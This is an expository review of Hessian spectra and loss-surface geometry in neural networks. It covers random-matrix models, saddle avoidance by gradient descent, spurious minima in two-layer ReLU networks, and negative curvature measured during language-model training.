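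The Hessians had negative eigenvalues at every stage of training. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so Meterez and colleagues also rescaled the Hessian this way. After rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones for batches of 64, and much larger for batches of 1,024. Nearly all of the eigenvectors for these negative eigenvalues lay in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect that this type of layer contains nearly dead units, whose gradients are almost always zero. The running estimate for such a unit is tiny, and dividing by it inflates any curvature. Rescaling changes the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative.

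The negative curvature had little effect on training over short periods. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss around a checkpoint with a quadratic function that kept G and left out R. From the checkpoint at 90% of training, this function predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for a further 8% to 10% of the run. From checkpoints in the first half of training, it stopped being accurate within 2% of the run.

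Other models show more negative curvature. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, measured the Hessian eigenvalues of a Llama model with about a billion weights during training that rounds the weights to between one and three bits. The shares of positive and negative eigenvalues were comparable. After 80,000 steps, 41% of the eigenvalues lay within 0.001 of zero in 3-bit training and 63% in 1-bit training. Part of this difference comes from the fixed cutoff. The largest eigenvalue was about 6 with three bits and below 1 with one bit, so a window of ±0.001 is wider relative to the largest eigenvalue in 1-bit training. Li and colleagues conclude that training stalls near saddle points.

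The largest models have the most extreme eigenvalues and the least reliable measurements. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter model and found an eigenvalue of about −82,000 on Wikipedia text. Its spectral weight of 2.3 × 10^−11 corresponds to one or two directions out of 70 billion. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also ran ten steps and found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They call the result only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

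That reservation matters because each data set defines a different loss with a different Hessian. Granziol tested this on Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public. For the 12-billion-weight model, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the estimate used more of the training data. On data from outside the training set, a larger sample reduced all the eigenvalues, but large negative ones remained. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative eigenvalues both increased when the estimate used 0.01% of the training data instead of 1%. A spectrum from a small sample can therefore show negative curvature that the full training loss doesn't have.

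### Where the semicircle fails

Granziol (2020) examined the Hessian spectra of two image classifiers at the end of training. Both spectra had a sharp peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk and outliers on both sides. The spin-glass model of a network predicts a semicircular spectrum, which has none of these features.

Each part of the Hessian also fails to match its usual model. Theorists often treat G as a Wishart matrix. With three weights for every rank-one term, roughly the ratio for Granziol's larger classifier, two thirds of the eigenvalues would be zero and the rest would lie between about 0.5 and 7.5 times the average. The measured spectrum had no gap between the zero and nonzero eigenvalues. Most of the nonzero ones were close to zero, and larger ones were rapidly rarer. The residual part, which theorists model as a GOE matrix, also had a sharp peak at zero and some outliers, smaller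 than those of G.

Granziol found closer matches in products of several random matrices and in matrices with most entries set to zero, both of which have the peak at zero. However, the evidence is only that the curves look similar. The formula fitted to R gives the density of the complex eigenvalues of a non-symmetric product, but a Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real.

Granziol also argues that the spin-glass results break down without an exact GOE matrix, because their proofs use a bound of the form e^(−CN²) that relies on Gaussian entries. This overstates the need for Gaussian entries, since an earlier section showed that independent entries with light tails also give an exponent of order N², with a different constant.

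A few outliers do not remove the N² law. Suppose H = J + A, where J is a GOE matrix and A has rank m. If J has more than m negative eigenvalues, some direction has negative curvature in J and none in A, so H has a negative eigenvalue too. H can therefore have only positive eigenvalues if J has at most m negative ones. Each negative eigenvalue allowed in J raises the probability by a factor of at most about 3.73^N. With m = 100 and N = 10,000, this raises the natural logarithm of the probability by at most about 1.3 million, from about −27 million. The outliers do matter for the finer prediction that critical points form layers by index, because that depends on the exact positions of the lowest few eigenvalues.

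Most of the bulk lies close to zero, which rules out the N² law for networks. This happens because G has low rank or a rapidly falling spectrum, and because R shrinks with the error.

### Neighbouring eigenvalues repel as in the GOE

Random-matrix theory is much more successful at the scale of the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021) studied these gaps in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*. They used networks with about 8,000 to 20,000 weights and computed every eigenvalue exactly, because Lanczos estimates cannot resolve the gaps.

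The gaps are much smaller where eigenvalues are dense. To compare them, Baskerville and colleagues "unfolded" the spectrum by replacing each eigenvalue with its expected rank, which makes the average gap 1 everywhere. They estimated the expected ranks from the spectra of many batches of 64 examples. As a check, they also computed the ratio of each gap to the one before it, which doesn't require that estimate. They left out eigenvalues smaller than 10^−20, which a computer cannot distinguish from zero. These were 29% to 40% of the total in their largest network on MNIST.

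The remaining gaps closely followed Wigner's curve for the GOE, although none of the spectra was close to a semicircle. The agreement held before and after training, for image data and for a data set on bicycle rentals with only 13 input features.

This success doesn't carry over to the probability that every eigenvalue is positive, because a matrix can have GOE spacings even if it cannot have a negative eigenvalue. This is true of two matrices in the same study, the Gauss–Newton matrix of the bicycle network and the Hessian of a classifier without hidden layers. The classifier's outputs are linear in the weights, so R is exactly zero.

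The spacings between eigenvalues don't determine where the spectrum lies. Adding 20 to every eigenvalue of a GOE matrix with N = 100 leaves each gap unchanged and makes the matrix almost certainly positive definite. Unfolding also discards the spectrum's overall shape. Replacing every eigenvalue λ of a GOE matrix with e^λ makes all the eigenvalues positive but leaves the unfolded gaps unchanged.

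The Coulomb gas calculation leads to the same conclusion. In it, the typical distance between every pair of eigenvalues shrinks by a factor of √3. With N = 100, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbours. If only the distances between neighbours shrank, the probability would fall by a factor of about 10^24 instead of 10^1193, and it would decay exponentially in N. The N² in the exponent therefore comes from eigenvalues far apart in the spectrum.

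In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues explain why the pattern of gaps between neighboring eigenvalues is so regular. The semicircle law relies on independent matrix entries, which real systems rarely have. The gaps depend mainly on the matrix being real and symmetric, so they follow the same curve in a much wider class of random matrices.

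### A Wishart matrix plus a GOE matrix

A more realistic model treats the two parts of the Hessian separately. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, modelled the Hessian of a squared loss as the sum of a Wishart matrix for G and a GOE-like matrix for R. They assumed that the weights and data are independent Gaussians and that the two matrices are independent of each other, so the eigenvectors of one have no special alignment with those of the other.

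The model has two parameters. One is φ, the number of weights per data point. The other is the energy ε, which is half the mean squared residual. Since R is proportional to the residuals, the variance of its eigenvalues is proportional to ε. In units where the average eigenvalue of G is 1 and the variance of R's eigenvalues is 2ε, the lowest eigenvalue of the sum for large N is the maximum over y > 0 of

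1/(1 + φy) − 1/y − 2εy.

This follows from the rule for adding large random matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated. We can check it in two special cases. When φ is close to 0, G is the identity and the maximum is 1 − 2√(2ε), the lower edge of a semicircle shifted by 1. When ε = 0 and φ is below 1, the maximum is (1 − √φ)², the lower edge of a Wishart spectrum.

Setting the maximum to zero gives the critical energy

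ε_c = [1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2)] / 16.

| Weights per data point, φ | Critical energy, ε_c |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 0.75 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0 |

Below ε_c the spectrum lies above zero, and almost every critical point is a minimum, whatever the dimension. Just above ε_c, the share of negative eigenvalues grows as (ε − ε_c)^(3/2), the same exponent as in Bray and Dean's theory of Gaussian fields. Pennington and Bahri's simulations support this exponent.

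In this model, the N² law holds again at any fixed energy above ε_c. A fixed share of the eigenvalues is then typically negative, and making them all positive requires changing about N² independent matrix entries. When φ > 1, G is zero along N − n directions, and R restricted to them is a GOE matrix of that size, so the probability that every eigenvalue is positive is at most P_(N−n). With 79,510 weights and a Gauss–Newton part of rank 9,000, as in the MNIST network above, this bound would be about 10 to the power −590 million.

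That number doesn't apply to real networks because all the entries of R depend on the same residuals. Halving the residuals halves all of R, so R can shrink without an improbable coincidence among its entries. Whether the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues therefore depends mainly on the error, which plays a role similar to that of the common shift in the Hessian of a Gaussian random field.

The assumptions are still strong. Granziol's spectra show that neither part has its assumed shape, so a critical energy computed from those shapes will be wrong for a real network. The two parts are also not independent, since the same weights and data determine both. At φ ≥ 1 the model also conflicts with the condition for a critical point, because a Gaussian matrix of gradients almost surely has linearly independent rows, which forces every critical point to have zero error.

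Pennington and Bahri left one of their own results unexplained. When they trained networks to memorise data, the final energy was close to ½(1 − φ)². Both this energy and ε_c, the energy at which saddles disappear in the model, reach zero at φ = 1, but near that point ε_c shrinks as (1 − φ)³. The final energy in training was therefore not ε_c.

### Outliers and sampling noise

Baskerville and colleagues' 2022 model drops the GOE and Wishart assumptions altogether. It describes the Hessian measured on a batch of b examples as

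H = s(b)X + A.

Here A is the true Hessian, averaged over all possible data, and X is the noise from using a finite batch. The factor s(b) decreases as the batch grows. The spectrum of A has a few outliers and a bulk of any shape. X may have a spectrum of almost any shape, but its eigenvectors must have no preferred direction, roughly like the axes of a random rotation. Mathematicians have proved this property for many types of random matrix, and Baskerville and colleagues argue that it probably holds for real networks.

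The model predicts how far noise moves an outlier. In the simplest case, the bulk of A is at zero and the noise has a semicircular spectrum from −2σ to 2σ. An eigenvalue θ of A then appears in the measured Hessian at

θ + σ²/θ,

provided that its size is greater than σ. Otherwise it disappears into the noise.

Suppose that the true Hessian has outliers at 10 and −3. With noise of scale σ = 5, the measured spectrum has a bulk from −10 to 10 and one outlier at 12.5. The true eigenvalue at −3 is hidden in the bulk, and the negative eigenvalues in the measurement come from noise. If σ falls as 1/√b, where b is the sample size, a sample 100 times larger reduces σ to 0.5. The bulk then runs from −1 to 1, and the outliers appear at 10.03 and −3.08.

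The Pythia measurements are consistent with this. On the training data, the negative eigenvalues vanished as the sample grew, as they would if they came mostly from noise. On the other data, they shrank but persisted, which suggests that the true Hessian of that loss has negative eigenvalues.

The semicircle in this example is only an illustration. For a classifier without hidden layers, no batch Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue, so the noise spectrum must have a different shape. Baskerville and colleagues' general formula uses the actual noise spectrum. They compared its predictions with the outliers of several real networks, and they regard the agreement as indirect evidence that large networks share the small-scale statistics of the GOE. The model takes A's eigenvalues as an input, so it doesn't predict their signs.

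## Does the rarity of minima say where gradient descent ends up?

The rarity of minima does not determine where gradient descent ends up. Minima can be a tiny share of a function's critical points and still be numerous. Descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle with negative curvature, however common such saddles are. In some small networks, most training runs end at poor minima, while large networks often stop improving at points where the gradient is not zero.

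### A small share of a large number

If a function of N variables has e^(aN) critical points, and a share e^(−bN) of them are minima, then it has e^((a−b)N) minima. Their number grows with N whenever a exceeds b, even though their share shrinks. In the spherical spin glass with p = 3, a = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347 is only slightly larger than b = 1/3. The table uses only these leading exponentials.

| N | Critical points | Share that are minima | Minima |
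|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^−15 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^150 | 2 × 10^−145 | 6 × 10^5 |
| 10,000 | 1 × 10^1505 | 2 × 10^−1448 | 3 × 10^57 |

If a function has about e^(aN) critical points, the N² law gives an average of about exp(aN − 0.275N²) minima, which falls below 1 once N exceeds 3.6a. Even for a = 10, this happens from N = 37 onward. The rarity of minima therefore implies that there are none only if their share decays about as fast as under the N² law, but in most random functions it decays only exponentially.

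Defenders of the random-matrix picture can reply that the height of the minima matters more than their number. Almost all the minima of this spin glass have energies between −1.657N and −1.633N, so the highest of these is within 1.5% of the lowest. But this reply depends on the link between height and curvature rather than on the rarity of minima, and that link is weaker in other models. In a Gaussian field where height accounts for only half the variance of the shift shared by all the Hessian's eigenvalues, a large enough region contains many minima at average height.

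### Why descent avoids saddles

Gradient descent with step size α replaces a point x by x − α∇f(x). In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues call a critical point a strict saddle if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, a definition that includes maxima. They prove that descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero if α is below 1/L, where L is an upper limit on the size of the curvature anywhere.

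The proof starts with points close to the saddle, where each step multiplies the distance from the saddle along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − αλ_i. This factor is below 1 for a positive eigenvalue and above 1 for a negative one, so a point can converge to the saddle only if it has no component along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. Such points form a surface with fewer than N dimensions, so they have zero volume.

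A distant starting point could still land exactly on this surface after many steps. Because α is below 1/L, each step is a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse, so running it backwards from a set of zero volume gives another set of zero volume. Combining these sets over every possible number of steps still gives a set of zero volume.

Gradient descent can reliably end up at minima even when they are a tiny share of the critical points. For the sum cos x₁ + … + cos x_N, that share is 2^−N, or about 8 × 10^−31 when N = 100. With a step size below 1, each step moves every coordinate towards the nearest odd multiple of π, where the cosine is lowest, unless the coordinate starts exactly on an even multiple. A random start therefore converges to a minimum with probability 1.

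Those minima are all equally good, but a small change makes most of them poor. Suppose each of the 100 one-variable functions has a deep minimum and a shallow one per period, and each minimum attracts half of the starting points. Minima are still 2^−100 of the critical points, and descent still always finds one. But it finds the best one with probability 2^−100, and a typical run ends with about 50 coordinates in shallow minima. Lee and colleagues note that random-field models are relevant to the quality of minima, because critical points with more positive eigenvalues have lower values on average in those models. A sum of unrelated functions has a similar but weaker link, which does not prevent the poor outcome.

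Later work extends the theorem. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that are not isolated and does not require a single limit L for the whole space. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers several other methods, including coordinate descent, which updates a few variables at a time.

The theorem doesn't cover saddles without a negative eigenvalue. On the function x³, gradient descent from a small positive x converges to zero, although zero is not a minimum. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that descent avoids some saddles of this type, including connected sets of them, and conjectures a broader version that would apply to many networks with linear units.

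### How long it takes to leave a saddle

Avoiding a saddle in the limit does not rule out a long delay near it. If the curvature in the downhill direction is −κ, a starting distance δ grows to r after about

ln(r/δ) / ln(1 + ακ)

steps. With the earlier example's curvature of −0.01 and step size of 0.1, a start a millionth of the way to r takes about 13,800 steps, and a start a million times closer takes only twice as long. If δ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and r, the chance that escape takes more than 10,000 steps is 1 in 22,000. With ten equally curved downhill directions, all ten starting distances must be that small, and the chance is about 10^−43.

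This supports one part of the random-matrix picture. High saddles in a random field typically have many directions of negative curvature, so descent leaves them quickly. It is slower to leave saddles with a few weakly negative eigenvalues, but in a spin glass these are nearly as low as the minima, so a delay there matters little.

For some models, researchers can prove that every point with high loss has a direction in which the loss decreases. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) proves this within a bounded region for a model of transitions between V states with a penalty on large weights. Every point in that region whose loss is above a target level has either a large gradient or a negative eigenvalue of at least a guaranteed size. That guaranteed size shrinks as 1/V when the other constants are fixed, so the time within which escape is guaranteed grows in proportion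 to V.

### Poor minima in two-layer networks

No such guarantee holds even for simple ReLU networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a network that adds up the outputs of n ReLU units. The targets came from a network of the same type with k units, whose weight vectors were perpendicular to each other and had length 1. The loss was the exact average over all possible Gaussian inputs. A solution with zero loss exists whenever n is at least k.

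For each pair of sizes up to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. A small gradient and positive eigenvalues at the final point do not by themselves prove that a minimum is nearby, because the computer rounds numbers and the Hessian changes from point to point. Safran and Shamir bounded both effects and verified that a true minimum lay within 2 × 10^−6 of nearly every suspected one.

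| Units in the target, k | Weights when n = k | Runs ending in a poor minimum, n = k | The same with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 225 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 361 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

The failure rate rises with the number of weights, whereas the rarity argument would suggest that it falls. Most runs end at these minima, whatever share of the critical points they make up. The minima also persist when the input has more dimensions than the target has units, and for most targets with random weight vectors in high dimension.

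How bad these minima are depends on what they are compared with. A network that always outputs the best constant has a loss of about 0.17k. The average loss at the poor minima, 0.020 to 0.033, is 1% to 2.4% of that. One can reasonably argue that these minima are nearly as good as the global ones, as the spin-glass model suggests they should be.

Extra units can remove poor minima. Safran and Shamir found none in any network of up to 20 units that had two more units than the target. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one unit turns one family of these minima into saddles, and that adding two does so for all the families it studies without creating new minima. This resembles Fisher's argument about evolution, in which each new dimension may offer a way up from a peak. But the benefit depends on how many more units the network has than the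 task needs. Increasing n and k together also adds dimensions, yet it makes training fail more often.

### Hessians shaped by symmetry

Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, calculated the Hessians of the same networks at both global and poor minima. At a global minimum with k = 20, the 400 eigenvalues are approximately:

| Eigenvalue | Number of times it occurs |
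|---|---|
| 0.09 | 190 |
| 0.41 | 170 |
| 0.25 | 19 |
| 5.25 | 19 |
| 2.8 | 1 |
| 5.8 | 1 |

In a GOE matrix, two eigenvalues are equal with probability zero, but here 190 are exactly equal because of symmetry. Reordering the hidden units and the input coordinates in the same way leaves both the loss and this minimum unchanged, so the loss has the same curvature along a direction and along every direction that such a reordering produces from it. The directions therefore fall into groups that share an eigenvalue, and the number of groups stays the same as the network grows. The poor minima keep most of this symmetry, and the symmetric ones have between 6 and 22 distinct eigenvalues.

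The Hessian is also a poor guide to whether a minimum is good. In one family of poor minima, which Arjevani and Field call type A, the loss approaches 0.18 as k grows, yet the eigenvalues differ from those of the global minimum by only about 1/√k. In another, type II, the loss falls as 0.30/k. Training from the usual random starting weights often reaches type II and rarely reaches type A, and Arjevani and Field leave open why. So two minima can both have almost the same curvature as a global minimum, yet training can be much more likely to reach one than the other.

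The eigenvalues repeat exactly because the task is unusually symmetric. Real data would spread out the eigenvalues in each group, so this example doesn't contradict the GOE-like gaps that Baskerville and colleagues measured in trained networks. But it shows that a random matrix can be a poor model at the points where training stops.

### Whether training reaches critical points

All of these arguments assume that training approaches a critical point. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2021) by measuring the gradient over the whole training set. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, and Transformer-XL, a language model, on Wikipedia text. In both cases the loss levelled off while the gradient stayed well above zero. Training the classifier for 300 passes through the data instead of 90 did not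 bring its gradient to zero, and smaller step sizes led to larger gradients. On the smaller CIFAR-10 data set, the gradient could go to zero.

They illustrate the cause with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose curvature never exceeds 100. Gradient descent settles at a minimum with a step size of 0.01, but with 0.04 it overshoots and ends up jumping between a few points forever. The loss averaged over time is then steady, even though the gradient at each of those points is not zero.

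On a quadratic function, gradient descent with step size α is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/α, and neural networks often train close to this limit. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), small attention models were trained on all their data at once. Their largest eigenvalue stayed 5% to 14% above the limit, and two to six eigenvalues exceeded it at every step. Since L is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, these runs also break the condition α < 1/L in the theorem of Lee and colleagues. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues found that language models with 43 million to 787 million weights often train near a similar limit, adjusted for random batches and the optimiser. The models move away from that limit when the batches are small or the step size falls far enough.

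A defender can answer that a network bouncing across a narrow valley is still close to the valley floor, where the slope is small. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) partially tests this by training a language model with 6.6 million weights and then taking 100 steps of gradient descent on the entire training set. The length of the gradient fell to 0.06, about a thousandth of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, but the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues, so the point was not a minimum.

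Even the small gradient does not show how close the network is to a critical point. If the gradient pointed along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, about 56, the slope would vanish 0.001 away. If it pointed along a direction with curvature 0.01, the slope would vanish 6 units away, a tenth of the length of the weight vector. The squared gradient is also 36 million times the cutoff that Frye and colleagues needed to identify critical points in their small linear network, although cutoffs for such different networks are not directly comparable.

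Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, makes it even less likely that training ends at a critical point. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. In ordinary gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the loss. Shrinking the layer's weights lowers this sum, so the sum has no critical point where those weights are nonzero.

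Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, works out what happens instead. The gradient is perpendicular to the layer's weights, so each step lengthens them, and weight decay shortens them again. The two effects balance when

(length of gradient) / (length of weights) = √(2λ/γ),

where λ is the strength of the decay and γ is the step size. Cutting the step size a hundredfold therefore raises the balancing ratio tenfold. In a language model with 120 million weights, the gradient more than doubled near the end of training, and a corrected form of weight decay largely removed the rise. Defazio measured gradients on batches, which are mostly noise in such models, so this is weaker evidence about the full gradient than Zhang and colleagues' measurements.

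### Negative curvature late in training

Negative eigenvalues can persist late in training, but this does not establish that networks stall near saddles. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) moved the 3.3 million weights of an image classifier along one eigenvector at a time and recorded the largest fall in the loss. The best single directions had negative curvature, and the possible gain along them stayed about the same throughout training, while the gain along directions of positive curvature shrank. The positive directions still offered more in total because there were more of them. These results cover only the most extreme eigenvalues, less than 0.01% of the spectrum.

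The finding suggests that ordinary optimisers use negative curvature badly, but it doesn't show that a saddle is holding them back. Along the direction of most negative curvature, the quadratic approximation was accurate only for a short distance. Beyond that, the loss fell much less than the approximation predicted. The directions of negative curvature also changed quickly. The direction with the most negative curvature at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps.

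Small ripples can produce this pattern. Granziol and Juarev use the example of a bowl with fine waves on it,

½(x² + y²) + B sin(ωx) sin(ωy).

With B = 0.001 and ω = 100, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 11 and −9, although the waves are only 0.001 high. Measuring curvature over a distance of several waves would average out most of their effect and show the curvature of the bowl.

Cai and colleagues made the broadest measurements for language models, covering more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. Because single batches exaggerate negative curvature, they estimated the lowest eigenvalue of the full Hessian by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian of a fresh batch. After the first phase of training, when the step size rises, the lowest eigenvalue was usually negative, but its magnitude was at most about a tenth of the highest eigenvalue's.

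That is enough to make training diverge if the curvature stays constant. At a step size of 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, a negative eigenvalue a tenth as large would multiply the distance along its eigenvector by 1.2 at each step, or about a thousandfold in 38 steps. The quadratic approximation to the loss did diverge at every step size, while the real training runs stayed stable. Negative curvature in these models must therefore change or disappear as the weights move.

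These measurements are hard to reconcile with those of Meterez and colleagues, who also rescaled the Hessian to account for the optimiser but found negative eigenvalues at least as large in magnitude as the positive ones. Differences in architecture or in how much data each estimate used may explain the disagreement, but neither study shows whether they do.

### Connected sets of solutions

When a network has more weights than the data can determine, its best solutions are not isolated points. With squared loss and one output, fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations in N unknown weights. Where the gradients of the n outputs are linearly independent, the solutions form a surface of dimension N − n. A network with 79,510 weights that fits ten outputs on each of 1,000 images satisfies 10,000 equations, which leaves 69,510 free directions.

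Adding units can also join separate solutions. A linear network with one hidden unit and output uv can produce the target 1 with u = v = 1 or with u = v = −1. No path of solutions connects them, since u would have to pass through zero, where the output is zero. With two hidden units and output u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, setting

u₁ = v₁ = cos t and u₂ = v₂ = sin t

gives an output of 1 for every t. Turning t from 0 to π moves the first unit's weights from 1 to −1 without any change in the loss. Counting dimensions does not prove that the solutions of a larger network form a single connected set, but it does rule out isolated ones.

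Such a valley can have negative curvature close to its floor. The function ½(2 + cos z)x² is zero for every z when x = 0. At x = 0.1 and z = 0, the loss is 0.015 and the curvature along z is −0.005, because the valley widens in that direction. Although the curvature is negative in one direction, as at a saddle, descent along x leads straight to a solution. Halving x divides both the loss and the negative curvature by four. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) uses a model of this kind to predict that the sum of the negative eigenvalues is proportional to the training loss, and finds this linear relation in a trained network.

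Safran and Shamir cite several proofs that networks have no poor minima if they are large enough compared with their data. These results are consistent with the random-matrix picture's conclusion that high dimension removes poor minima, but they depend on the number of weights relative to the number of examples, not on repulsion between eigenvalues.

Large language models usually fall outside this case. The ones Meterez and colleagues trained had far fewer weights than tokens of text, so they could not fit every token exactly, and the negative curvature in their Hessians need not shrink to zero as training continues.
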